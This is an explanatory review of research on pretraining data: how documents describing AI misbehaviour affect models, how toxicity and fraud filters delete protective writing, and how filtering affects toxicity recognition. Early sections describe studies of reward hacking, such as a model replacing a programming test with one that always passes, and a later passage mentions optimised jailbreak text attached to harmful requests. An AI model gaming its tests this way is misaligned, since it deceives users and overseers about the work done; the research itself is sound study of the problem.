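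However, the synthetic documents described how AI systems behave, and the test told the model that it was an AI system. A warning about telephone fraud describes what criminals do, which gives a chatbot no particular reason to behave like one. How the documents described good behaviour also seems to have mattered, since Tice and colleagues got much weaker results when they tried fiction with virtuous AI characters. They suggest that long stories contain too much plot and scenery, and that these stories were too unlike the high-stakes choices in the test.

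Documents in which the AI chose badly, when spread throughout training, raised bad choices by only six points on the covered scenarios and hardly at all on the others. After the later training, that model did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues say early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. But when they added such documents only in the last 1 percent of pretraining, bad choices rose to 73.5 percent on covered scenarios. After the later training the rate was still 42.6 percent, against 33.5 percent for the unfiltered model. They have no clear explanation for the whole pattern.

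Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per collection, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. Choosing between two written answers is also much easier than avoiding misbehavior during a long task, and the models were far smaller than the leading ones. Models trained on the good examples scored two to four points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. After the researchers trained the models further on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them began to misbehave more broadly, including the one that had started with the best examples.

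### Documents about cheating

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a similar test on models that had already finished pretraining. Their paper, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, is about reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by exploiting how its work is graded instead of doing what the user wanted. For example, a model asked to write a program might replace the test of its work with one that always passes.

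They generated two sets of documents. In one, Claude often cheats like this. In the other, it never does and tries to do what the user intended. Neither set contained worked demonstrations of cheating, and both used words related to it about equally often. If a model reacted only to how often cheating came up, the two sets should have had similar effects.

The two sets of documents mostly had opposite effects. In the largest model, documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, while documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5 percent. In a model from the Haiku line, the first set raised the rate from 4.1 to 7.2 percent and the second lowered it to 2.9 percent. Some of the other models didn't show this pattern. Some of the hacks were mild, such as an overenthusiastic product review, and a harmless answer could count as a hack.

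The models did pick up a little of what the honest documents argued against. Hu and colleagues also counted how often the models wrote about maximising their reward while working through a task. In the largest model, this rose from 0.5 percent to 7.3 percent after the documents about cheating, and to 2.2 percent after the documents about honesty. The researchers think the honest documents had this effect because some of them argued that following the user's wishes is the best way to get a high reward, which would have given the model the idea of aiming for reward along with a reason to behave well. In Haiku the increase was much smaller, from 0.1 to 0.3 percent.

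The effect on serious cheating was tiny. Haiku models trained on the cheating documents tried to replace the programming test in 0.09 percent of cases, compared with 0.02 percent for models trained without them. Realistic further training reduced successful replacements to zero or within error of zero, and it weakened the milder effects without always removing them. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary. They used roughly 92 million tokens about honesty and 150 million about cheating, far more text on one narrow subject than a model would normally see.

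### Should people stop publishing warnings about AI?

Research papers that describe how an AI system might deceive its developers are protective writing, and they end up in training data. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), an annotated web page, quotes researchers who saw signs that earlier papers of this sort had influenced their models in some tests. They also suspect that pretraining had taught the models to associate reward hacking with misconduct in general, so that models which learned to hack went on to misbehave in other ways. Telling a model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced this other misbehavior. If they are right, the disapproval of hacking in the training text made matters worse, because models that learned to hack also picked up the other bad behavior associated with it.

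The Effective Altruism Forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* argues from Anthropic's experiment that publishing descriptions of what a dangerous AI might do could make future systems more likely to do it. The experiment gives this some support, but it tested a large volume of text asserting that Claude cheats, which is different from a paper explaining how to detect cheating. Withholding these descriptions also has a drawback, since other researchers can't prepare for a threat they haven't heard of. Tice and colleagues' results also suggest that developers don't have to rely on secrecy. Their model trained on all the usual gloomy writing about AI, plus examples of good choices, made bad choices less than a third as often as the model trained with most of that writing removed.

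## Do data filters delete protective text along with harmful text?

Filters that match words, such as the blocklist Tice and colleagues used on text about AI, often delete protective text by mistake. Judging by published descriptions, they are still the most common kind. Filters that classify text by the writer's purpose do much better. In a test from October 2026, a commercial system flagged none of 133 warnings and lessons about harm. But even good filters have trouble with text that stays close to an attacker's words, such as a news report or a victim's account, and on some subjects such text is far more common than harmful text.

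### How a filter decides

Someone might write on a forum, "My ex wrote, 'You're pathetic, pay me or I'll post your nude photos', and the police told me not to pay." The post reports blackmail and passes on good advice, but blocklists, toxicity classifiers and language models could all misclassify it, for different reasons.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran two well-known blocklists over samples of web text. "Nude" was among the five most frequent matches for the Shutterstock list of sexual vocabulary, so a filter using that list would delete the forum post. The same filter would keep the blackmailer's original message if he had written "private photos". The five most frequent matches for the other list, taken from the slur collection Hatebase, included "married to".

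Developers train a toxicity classifier on comments that people have marked as abusive or acceptable. A simple classifier learns a weight for each word or short phrase, adds up the weights in a comment, and converts the total, s, into a probability of toxicity with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). Suppose the weights for the insult and the threat in the forum post add up to 1.5. The probability is 0.82, just above the cutoff of 0.8 that Stranisci and Hardmeier used for two of their classifiers. If the classifier had also learned a weight of −0.5 for "the police told me", the total would be 1.0 and the probability 0.73, so the filter would keep the post. A classifier can take account of context, but only if it was trained on enough comments in which people quote abuse to complain about it.

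A developer can also give a language model written instructions for judging each text. The developer can then ask about purpose, such as whether the writer is threatening anyone, and a correct answer would keep the forum post. If the developer only asks whether the text contains a threat, the post will be deleted even when the model answers correctly. The model may also mistake the person quoting the threat for the person who made it. Having a large model read trillions of tokens is also expensive, which helps explain why developers still use the cruder methods.

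### What developers say they use

Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and training collections and found eight approaches to filtering harmful text. Besides using blocklists and toxicity classifiers, developers exclude particular web addresses, take text only from trusted sources such as Wikipedia, or collect pages that Reddit users have upvoted. Some compare each page with examples of good writing, and a few involve people in choosing sources. Others say only that they follow their own safety policy. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 didn't mention a way of filtering harmful text, though their developers may have used one.

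The newest models in the survey date from about 2024, but later papers describe similar filtering. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) says most pretraining relies on simple filters that remove a small amount of text, such as pages from certain web addresses or pages with explicit profanity. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which documents an open training dataset, describes using keyword lists to filter out obscene and adult material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the language model's developers filtered out sexual content and personal data, and plan to add detection tailored to individual harms.

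Filters like these probably delete few fraud warnings, because they catch little fraud. A page about gift-card scams contains no profanity or sexual content, and neither does the scammer's script. The filters are much more likely to delete writing about sexual abuse and hatred. If developers add filters for fraud or hacking, as the Beam report suggests they may, those filters may also delete warnings about these subjects.

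The survey also tested seven filters on sentences and documents that named real people. The Hatebase list and the toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1 percent of the mentions, and the Shutterstock list removed between 1.6 and 4.2 percent, depending on the group of people. Filters that compare pages to examples of good writing removed far more. One that used Wikipedia as its model removed 15 percent of the sentences, but kept about nine in ten of those that the blocklists and toxicity classifiers had flagged. Such a filter could easily remove a plainly written forum post about a scam because it doesn't resemble an encyclopedia, even if no safety filter flags it.

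The classifiers didn't agree on what was toxic either. Of the sentences that one classifier flagged, another flagged only 35.8 percent. Whether a protective page is kept may therefore depend on which free classifier the developer uses.

### Counterspeech that models call hateful

Gligorić and colleagues used their pairs of posts and counterspeech replies to test models from 2024 and some older classifiers. When they asked GPT-4 whether a text used or only mentioned the offending language, it misclassified 20 percent of replies to hate speech and 23 percent of replies to misinformation as uses. It did better when they asked only whether the text was hateful, but it still labeled some of the replies hateful.

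| System | Replies wrongly called hateful | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, trained on the ToxiGen dataset | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 with instructions on use and mention | 1.6% | 22.4% |

The instructions in the last row defined use and mention and explained that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful. They also gave worked examples and told the model to reason step by step, deciding whether the words were used or mentioned before giving a verdict. On misinformation, they cut GPT-4's false alarms from 10.2 to 4.2 percent, while the share of false posts it missed rose from 8.0 to 10.4 percent. Definitions and examples each helped on their own, but combining them with step-by-step reasoning worked best. The rise in missed posts is small given that most of the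 replies were spared, and a developer could write similar instructions for a data filter.

The errors varied with the wording and subject of the replies. Replies that corrected claims about vaccines were especially likely to be called misinformation if they contained words such as "mRNA" and "gene", and less likely if they used strong words such as "fake" or "lying". GPT-4 also called 12.2 percent of replies about Jewish people hateful, compared with 0.8 percent of those about migrants.

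GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25 percent of the misinformation replies that contained quotation marks and 9.8 percent of those that didn't, even though quotation marks ought to make mention obvious. Judging from the percentages, probably only about 20 replies had quotation marks, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Gligorić and colleagues had expected more errors on replies with quotation marks, because people tend to quote word for word when the original language is particularly severe.

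Even simple classifiers can learn to spare counterspeech when their training examples require it. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested this on 144 sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Half used a misogynistic slur and half condemned its use. The researchers masked the slur in every sentence, so a classifier had to rely on the surrounding words, such as the Hindi for "wrong". The best classifier spared all 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 sentences that used the slur. This is encouraging, but the test covered only a few ways to condemn a word, and real replies can be sarcastic or phrased as questions.

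### Sentences that people would keep

Counterspeech datasets contain text chosen to be difficult. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested filters on text from ordinary web pages. They took sentences mentioning people's gender or region of origin from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran them through four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harm. Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and judged whether each should be removed, and what harm could come from keeping it or from removing it.

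The students would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of what the guardrails flagged. These figures aren't error rates for filters in general, because the researchers picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and those probably have the most doubtful flags. The two students gave the same answer 85 percent of the time, but much of that agreement could have been chance, because both usually answered "keep". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

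Their reasons are more informative. The table gives the number of sentences to which the researchers assigned each one.

| Subject | Harm from keeping | Harm from removing |
|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as goods (41) | Makes sex workers less visible (22) |
| Race | Turns people into racial objects (32) | Loses representation of a group (37) |
| Politics | Spreads a slanted account (17) | Loses a political viewpoint (54) |
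| Risky behaviour | Softly encourages it (35) | Loses practical information (76) |
| Hatred | Spreads hate and discrimination (14) | Loses first-person testimony (16) |

Practical information was the most common reason for keeping a sentence. One such sentence describes how doctors scrape the skin of a wart to examine what is underneath. The classifier that came with Dolma, an open collection of training data, flagged it as toxic, presumably because it mentions scraping and "tiny blood clots". A student wrote that removing it would deprive people with the condition of useful health information. The sentence gives medical information rather than a warning about an attacker, but a filter that makes this mistake could just as easily delete advice on examining an injury after an assault.

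Some of the other cases have no correct answer. The students marked an advertisement for webcam performers for removal because it objectified the performers, but they would have kept one for call girls because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. A more accurate filter wouldn't settle this, since somebody has to decide which harm matters more. Many of the sentences people wanted to keep weren't protective, including a hostile one about immigrants that a student valued as a political viewpoint.

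Stranisci and colleagues also argue that filters erase marginalised groups. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. But this comparison included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so it doesn't show what share of all writing about either group the list would remove. It suggests that words about sex and the body cause many of the flags on text about transgender people. A guide to help transgender people recognise abuse would need the same words.

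The filters also miss some harmful text. One guardrail detected 2,948 sentences with stereotypes or toxic language that had passed all four.

### Sorting pages by intent

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to keep such text by adding a third label, "topical", to the labels safe and toxic. Topical pages discuss a harm without promoting it, as news reports, criticism, research and advice do. Toxic pages encourage the harm or help people commit it. In the category for illegal activities, cybersecurity awareness material is topical and a detailed guide to financial fraud is toxic. The FTC's guide to family-emergency scams would also be topical, so a developer using the scheme would keep it.

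Mendu and colleagues applied the labels with a long GPT-4o prompt, which they refined with examples and step-by-step reasoning. To test the prompt, two experts labelled 491 web pages. The experts agreed with 87 percent of the prompt's toxic labels, and the prompt caught 79 percent of all the toxic pages. About 80 percent of the pages that Perspective flagged were toxic, but it caught only 51 percent of the toxic pages.

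Perspective works on short comments, so the researchers cut each page into pieces of 500 characters and scored the page by its highest-scoring piece. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless piece in 100, and the errors are independent, a page of 50 pieces has a 39 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^50). A detailed guide about abuse is therefore more likely to be filtered out than a short leaflet, even if its sentences are just as harmless.

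The GPT-4o prompt had the most trouble with what Mendu and colleagues call reporting pages, which repeat a hateful statement or describe a violent incident without defending it, much as the local news story about Jay Mattier repeated the scammer's words. In the hate and violence category, only 73 percent of the pages the prompt marked as toxic were actually toxic, and it found 61 percent of the toxic pages. The researchers attribute both figures to the reporting pages.

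They also used the prompt's labels to train HarmFormer, a model small enough to run on millions of pages with little compute. It had the same weakness, and most of its false alarms were reporting pages. Its overall scores were slightly higher than the prompt's, but HarmFormer was scored on agreement with the prompt, so repeating the prompt's mistakes could raise its scores. The prompt didn't transfer well to other models. With Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model from Google, it found only 23 percent of the toxic pages.

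Sorting by intent still lets some usable instructions through. The scheme labels ethical hacking tutorials as topical because they teach people to find security flaws with permission, but someone without permission could follow the same steps.

### A test that includes warnings

None of these studies measured errors on a large set of warnings. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, did so with Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that flags dangerous messages for platforms. He assembled 2,332 messages and conversations in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. They covered payment fraud, recruitment of people to move stolen money, social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), romance scams, gambling harm and bullying. Some of the harmless ones were ordinary messages on the same subjects, such as a bank's real warning. Others were near-copies of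 harmful messages without the harmful parts, such as demands for money or secrecy.

| Kind of text | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Perpetrator's message | 774 of 814 (95.1%) |
| Victim describing a harm that is still going on | 232 of 258 (89.9%) |
| Third party reporting a harm that is still going on | 68 of 107 (63.6%) |
| Near-copy of a harmful message, made harmless | 10 of 171 (5.8%) |
| Ordinary message on the same subject | 8 of 624 (1.3%) |
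| Warning or educational text | 0 of 133 |
| Victim describing a harm that is over | 0 of 126 |
| Unrelated message | 0 of 99 |

The service let through all 133 warnings, even though they shared a subject with the scams, so it clearly does more than match vocabulary. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be nearly 3 percent, but that is far below the rates for replies to hate speech in most of the 2024 tests.

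The second and third rows should be read differently for training data. Tuzhykov counts those texts as harmful because a moderator should hear about a harm in progress, so when the service didn't flag 39 third-party reports, he counted those as failures. But a bystander who reports bullying isn't bullying anyone, so a developer who wants to keep protective writing would want to keep the report. A developer who used this service to filter training data would keep the leaflets and lose 300 of the 365 accounts from victims and bystanders. The service's customers want those alerts, but someone would have to change what it counts as harmful before it was suitable for filtering training data.

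Tuzhykov acknowledges several limits to his results. Language models wrote all the cases, mostly Claude and Gemini, and their writing seems easy for the service to classify. It caught 93.6 percent of the harmful cases from Claude and 89.5 percent of those from Gemini, but only 19 of 28 from a third model, Qwen. It also wrongly flagged 2 of Qwen's 26 harmless cases. The test leaves out working instructions and real links, which some security warnings contain. Tuzhykov also removed 22 cases as ambiguous, so the test lacks the cases that are hardest to judge. He was the only human reviewer.

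The study also covers only one version of one product, and 3.2 percent of the cases got different decisions across three identical runs. Tuteliq, which makes the service, engaged ImproveIT Solutions, which commissioned and paid for the study. Tuteliq could correct factual errors but had no control over the conclusions. Tuzhykov didn't test the service's settings for reports of harm, so the 63.6 percent figure may not apply when a platform uses them.

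Near-copies caused the most false alarms, and they are hard to both write and judge. An AI judge found that 38 of the 71 near-copies in Gemini's first attempt still contained the harmful part, so Tuzhykov had them rewritten. Seven of the ten final false alarms were on texts in Ukrainian, and he can't tell whether the service wrongly flagged them or they still contained some of the harm.

### When harmful pages are rare

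A filter with a low error rate can still delete as much protective text as harmful text if there is much more protective text. Mendu and colleagues used their prompt to estimate how common each kind of page is in widely used training collections. In C4, one of these collections, about 0.3 percent of pages promoted hate or violence and 2.8 percent discussed them, or about 3,000 and 28,000 pages per million.

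Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of 3,000 harmful pages and wrongly removes 10 percent of 28,000 harmless pages that discuss the harm, which is close to GPT-4's error rate on counterspeech without special instructions. It deletes 2,700 harmful pages and 2,800 harmless ones. If it also wrongly removes one in every 1,000 of the other 969,000 pages, it deletes 969 more harmless pages. Only about 42 percent of the deleted pages are then harmful, even though the filter classifies at least 90 percent of each kind of page correctly.

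For each harmful page it removes, a filter deletes this many protective pages:

(false-positive rate × number of protective pages) ÷ (recall × number of harmful pages)

In the example, the ratio of topical to harmful pages deleted is (0.10 × 28,000) ÷ (0.90 × 3,000), or about 1.04. If the collection had contained equal numbers of both kinds, it would have been 0.11. Lowering the false-positive rate to 2 percent, near GPT-4's rate with full instructions on replies to hate speech, would reduce the loss from 2,800 topical pages to 560. If only 300 pages in the million were harmful, the improved filter would still delete about two topical pages for every harmful one.

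In the original example, the filter deletes 10 percent of protective text however rare harmful text is. A developer might accept that loss, since 25,200 topical pages remain. But the errors in these studies aren't random. They fall on news reports that relay abuse and on replies that quote it, so the surviving pages may be mostly those with the least detail about what the attacker does.

Tuzhykov makes a similar calculation for platforms. On English messages about social engineering, the service flagged 92.5 percent of the harmful ones and 4.3 percent of the harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 messages were harmful, it would flag about 93 of them along with 426 harmless ones, so only 18 percent of its flags would be correct. He deliberately used harmless messages that were hard to classify, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms. Training data screened by a fraud filter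 would fall between his test messages and ordinary traffic, with many unrelated pages and a smaller number of warnings that closely resemble scams.

### How well can documents be separated?

The evidence supports using filters to separate clear warnings from clear attacks, at least for fraud and bullying. A developer can keep the FTC's guide and remove a scam caller's script without a filter that judges intent perfectly. But the developer needs to train or instruct the filter on both kinds of text and test it specifically on warnings, because an average score across mostly unrelated pages would hide its errors on them.

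It could also use a cheap filter to pick out suspicious pages, which would be a small part of the collection, and then have a language model judge their purpose before anything was deleted. People could check samples of the kept and deleted pages. This would save many warnings at a modest cost, but it wouldn't find harmful pages that the cheap filter had missed.

Reports and testimony are harder, partly because people don't fully agree about them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that whether a piece of data is harmful depends on its context. If a news story quotes most of a scam call, a filter that works on whole documents can keep or remove the story, but it can't keep only the warning.

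## Does a model trained on less toxic text recognise toxicity less well?

When a filter deletes abusive posts, and some of the reports and replies that quote them, the model has fewer examples of abuse to learn from. In experiments, small models trained on filtered text were slightly worse at recognising abuse, and a lot worse only when the filtering was very heavy. The experiments all concerned toxicity, meaning insults, threats, obscenity and hatred, and none tested the effect of deleting only the warnings.

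### Heavier and heavier filters

Filtering does make models less toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, the collection of web pages, and had them continue many harmless openings 25 times each. With the standard collection, at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic for 44 percent of the openings. Removing the most toxic 15 percent of documents cut this to 28 percent, and removing 78 percent cut it to 17 percent. Filtering also made the models worse at handling text, mainly text by and about marginalised groups.

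Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) also measured recognition in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on versions of C4 and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, research papers and code. For the toxicity experiments, they used Perspective to score every document from 0 to 1 and removed those above a cutoff. They also tried removing the documents with the lowest scores instead.

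The researchers then trained each model on labelled examples from four tests of recognising toxic text, and ran the tests. To measure toxic output, they gave the models prompts likely to provoke it and scored the results with Perspective. The table shows the average change in each measure compared with training on unfiltered C4.

| What the filter removed from C4 | Documents kept | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxicity |
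|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Documents with a word from a blocklist | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

Many developers would accept the cutoff of 0.7, which reduced toxic output by almost a quarter and recognition by 1.6 percent. The strictest cutoff looks worse when the four tests are considered separately, because most of the loss was on the two DynaHate tests, whose examples are meant to fool hate-speech detectors. On the harder of these, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. ToxiGen also contains implied hatred, so the model hadn't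 become worse at recognising disguised abuse in general.

Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost. Their two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test, as much as most of the filters' effects. But each stricter cutoff lowered the average recognition score on both C4 and the Pile, and chance is unlikely to produce the same order twice. Training on labelled examples may also have made up for part of the loss, in which case a model without that training would do worse than the table suggests.

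Having less text to learn from after strict filtering doesn't seem to be the main reason for the decline. When the researchers removed code and mathematics, which make up 19 percent of the Pile, recognition rose by 0.2 percent. When they removed books, which make up 7 percent, it fell by 1.3 percent. Books had more profanity, toxicity and sexual content than the other sources. Novels and histories mostly describe cruelty without addressing it to anyone, so descriptions of harm may help a model recognise it. This is weak evidence, because the effect is small and books differ from web pages in many other ways.

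The amount of text removed may affect general ability more than whether that text is toxic. Under the strictest toxicity filter, the models' scores on ordinary question-answering tests fell by 2.7 percent. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that removing toxic sentences slightly hurt very small models' performance, but removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt it just as much.

### A filter that improved recognition

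Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter, which keeps pages that resemble Wikipedia and books. The strictest version removed 54 percent of C4, and the model trained on the rest was 1.8 percent better at recognising toxicity. The caption to the full results says that quality filtering makes recognition worse, but this appears to be a mistake. The scores below the caption are almost unchanged for the mildest filter (−0.1 percent) and higher for the other three, and the main text and graph also show an improvement.

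Toxic output rose too, by 7 to 11 percent. A filter that selects well-written pages may keep literate accounts of violence and sex, which could explain the rise. The Wikipedia-based filter that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested also kept most of what toxicity filters had flagged. However, toxic output also rose by 9.7 percent when Longpre and colleagues removed the *highest*-quality pages, which doesn't fit this explanation. They conclude that a single quality score can't account for the results.

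A developer can't use the share of text a filter removes to predict how it will affect toxicity recognition. The toxicity filter that kept 61 percent of C4 damaged recognition the most, while the quality filter that kept 46 percent didn't damage it.

### Adding 4chan to clean text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead of removing it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 (roughly 20 billion tokens) plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models for each mixture. Because the amount of C4 was fixed, no model could do worse from having less clean text, but the models with more 4chan posts also trained on more text in total.

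The researchers showed each model four worked examples, then asked it whether statements from ToxiGen were toxic. The models' answers improved steadily as the share of 4chan in their training data rose, while their general knowledge hardly changed. At the same number of training tokens, the models scored between 31.2 and 32.8 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. These scores are not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

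Li and colleagues also looked for a representation of toxicity inside the models. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers fitted a linear probe to each head's activity on four-fifths of a set of 8,960 labelled statements and tested it on the rest. On average, the probes were only about 0.9 percentage points more accurate for the model trained with 25 percent 4chan data than for the model trained with none. However, the 4chan model had more heads whose probes were highly accurate, and those heads are the useful ones for controlling the model afterwards.

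A further check listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's internal direction for toxicity. About six were toxic for the model trained only on clean text, and about 11, including "stupid" and "mock", for the model also trained on 4chan. Both lists also contain names of groups, such as "Gay" in the first and "Jews" in the second, so the probes may respond partly to who a sentence is about. A model that responds this way would tend to flag counterspeech defending those groups.

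### Why rare concepts get tangled up with others

To explain why more toxic text might make toxicity easier to detect, Li and colleagues started from the idea that models represent concepts as directions in their internal activity. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and some must overlap. The researchers define the *entanglement* of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

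E(i) = the maximum, over all other concepts j, of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) and v(j) are vectors of length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. The absolute value makes an exactly opposite direction count as just as entangled as an identical one.

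Suppose the direction for "insulting" has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for "informal". If a developer moves the model's activity 10 units away from "insulting", it also moves 8 units away from "informal", and the model's writing starts to sound stiff. With an overlap of 0.2, it would move only 2 units away from "informal".

The researchers tested the idea on a toy network with only four internal dimensions. Its training text came from three simple rules, each of which repeats the same four symbols in its own pattern. Each rule can produce four distinct sequences, so the network had 12 to represent. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. In practice, the average entanglement of the common sequences was about 0.8.

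Li and colleagues then varied how often one of the rules appeared in the training text, training ten networks for each mixture. When the rule was rare, its sequences were more entangled than the others. As it became more common, their entanglement fell sharply towards that of the others. This makes sense if training reduces the total error, because confusing a rare sequence with a common one adds little to that error. By analogy, a model trained on filtered web pages may represent toxicity in a way that overlaps with some unrelated, more common concept.

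The researchers measured entanglement only in the toy networks. In Olmo-1B they measured probe accuracy, which shows how well a classifier can tell toxic text from harmless text but not how much toxicity overlaps with other concepts. Their explanation fits the Olmo-1B results, but they haven't tested it directly in that model.

### Easier to control, but more toxic without control

If a model has a clear direction for toxicity, a developer can push its activity the opposite way while it writes. Li and colleagues did this to the 30 attention heads with the best probes, at three strengths. The scores below are Perspective ratings of the models' continuations, from 0 to 100. The last column shows the average prediction error on ordinary web text, where a higher number means steering damaged the model more.

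| Training text and steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
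| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering it was less toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts, with almost the same prediction error. The lowest toxicity scores in the table are less impressive because they came from strong steering, which raised the 4chan model's error to 3.23. At that error, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4 percent, compared with 7 percent before steering.

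Comparing rows with similar errors is fairer. At errors of about 2.85 to 2.88, the 4chan model scored 8.2 on the ToxiGen prompts against 19.8 for the clean model, but 14.3 against 13.3 on the other set. So the 4chan model's advantage is large on ToxiGen but disappears on the other set once the steering is strong enough. Li and colleagues also chose the 10 percent mixture because it gave the best steered results, so the comparison slightly favours the 4chan model. With more than 10 percent 4chan data, steered toxicity rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's.

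Steering is rarely used commercially, so the results for ordinary training methods may matter more. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the clean model had a toxicity score of 38.9 on the ToxiGen prompts and the 10 percent model scored 27.5. After fine-tuning on good answers alone, the scores were much closer, at 39.3 and 37.6.

The researchers also tried to make the models comply with 200 harmful requests by attaching text that an algorithm had optimised to break their defences. Without steering, the attack worked on 80 percent of requests for the clean model and 82 percent for the other. With strong steering, it worked on 46 percent (92 requests) for the clean model and 38.5 percent (77 requests) for the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

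All these benefits depend on the developer's controls staying in place. Anyone with a published model's parameters can run it without steering and get the more toxic version. Filtering isn't permanent protection either. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators produced more unsafe images after further training on only safe ones, even when their original training had included no unsafe images. The study did not measure what the models could recognise.

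### The same forum without the insults

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, ran a comparison that helps rule out the possibility that Olmo-1B learned to recognise toxicity from forum conversation in general. This explanation was possible because 4chan threads contain slang, jokes and quarrels as well as hatred. They took an almost finished OLMo 1B, whose training text had already been filtered for toxicity, and trained it on about 4 billion more tokens.

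One version continued training on the original, filtered text. For a second, Wang and colleagues replaced about 5 percent of the text with Reddit documents that had failed the filter. A third got only the sentences from those documents that a classifier had rated harmless. The researchers then fitted linear probes to the models' activity and tested the probes on 2,000 reader comments, half of them toxic.

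The model trained on the complete documents recognised toxicity better, but it also wrote more toxic text. Training on the harmless sentences didn't improve recognition. In further runs with 20 to 320 million tokens of Reddit text, recognition kept improving as the amount grew. These results support the finding of Li and colleagues, using a different forum, different test comments and a different way of adding the text.

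The experiment doesn't show that a model has to be trained on abuse written by abusers to recognise toxicity. The classifier sorted sentences by how they sounded, so a reply that quoted an insult to condemn it could easily have been labelled toxic. The third model's training data would then have lacked that counterspeech as well as the abuse.

### Would a larger model lose as much?

The models in these studies had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues trained theirs on at most 26 billion tokens. Developers now train on trillions. If a filter left only one toxic token in every 10,000, a collection of 10 trillion tokens would still contain a billion of them, nearly five times as many as Wang and colleagues added in their main experiment. A large model might learn to recognise abuse well from what a filter misses. But if entanglement depends on how common a concept is relative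 to others, as the toy experiment suggests, a bigger collection with the same proportions wouldn't help much, though a larger model would have more dimensions to keep concepts apart.

No replication with a much larger model seems to have been published as of October 2026, though one could have gone unnoticed. The pattern also may not hold for other subjects, since Rathi and Radford's experiments on medical knowledge suggest the opposite. On safety more broadly, some evidence suggests that training only on safe text can make attacks on a model succeed more often.

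### The missing experiment on warnings

None of these studies removed only protective writing, and none specifically removed material about scams or abusive relationships. Longpre and colleagues' filters removed harmful and protective text together, so the loss of recognition could come from the missing abuse, the missing discussion of it, or both. With a cutoff of 0.7, their filter deleted 14 percent of C4, while Mendu and colleagues estimated that only about 3 percent of C4's pages promote or discuss hate or violence. Much of the deleted text therefore did neither.

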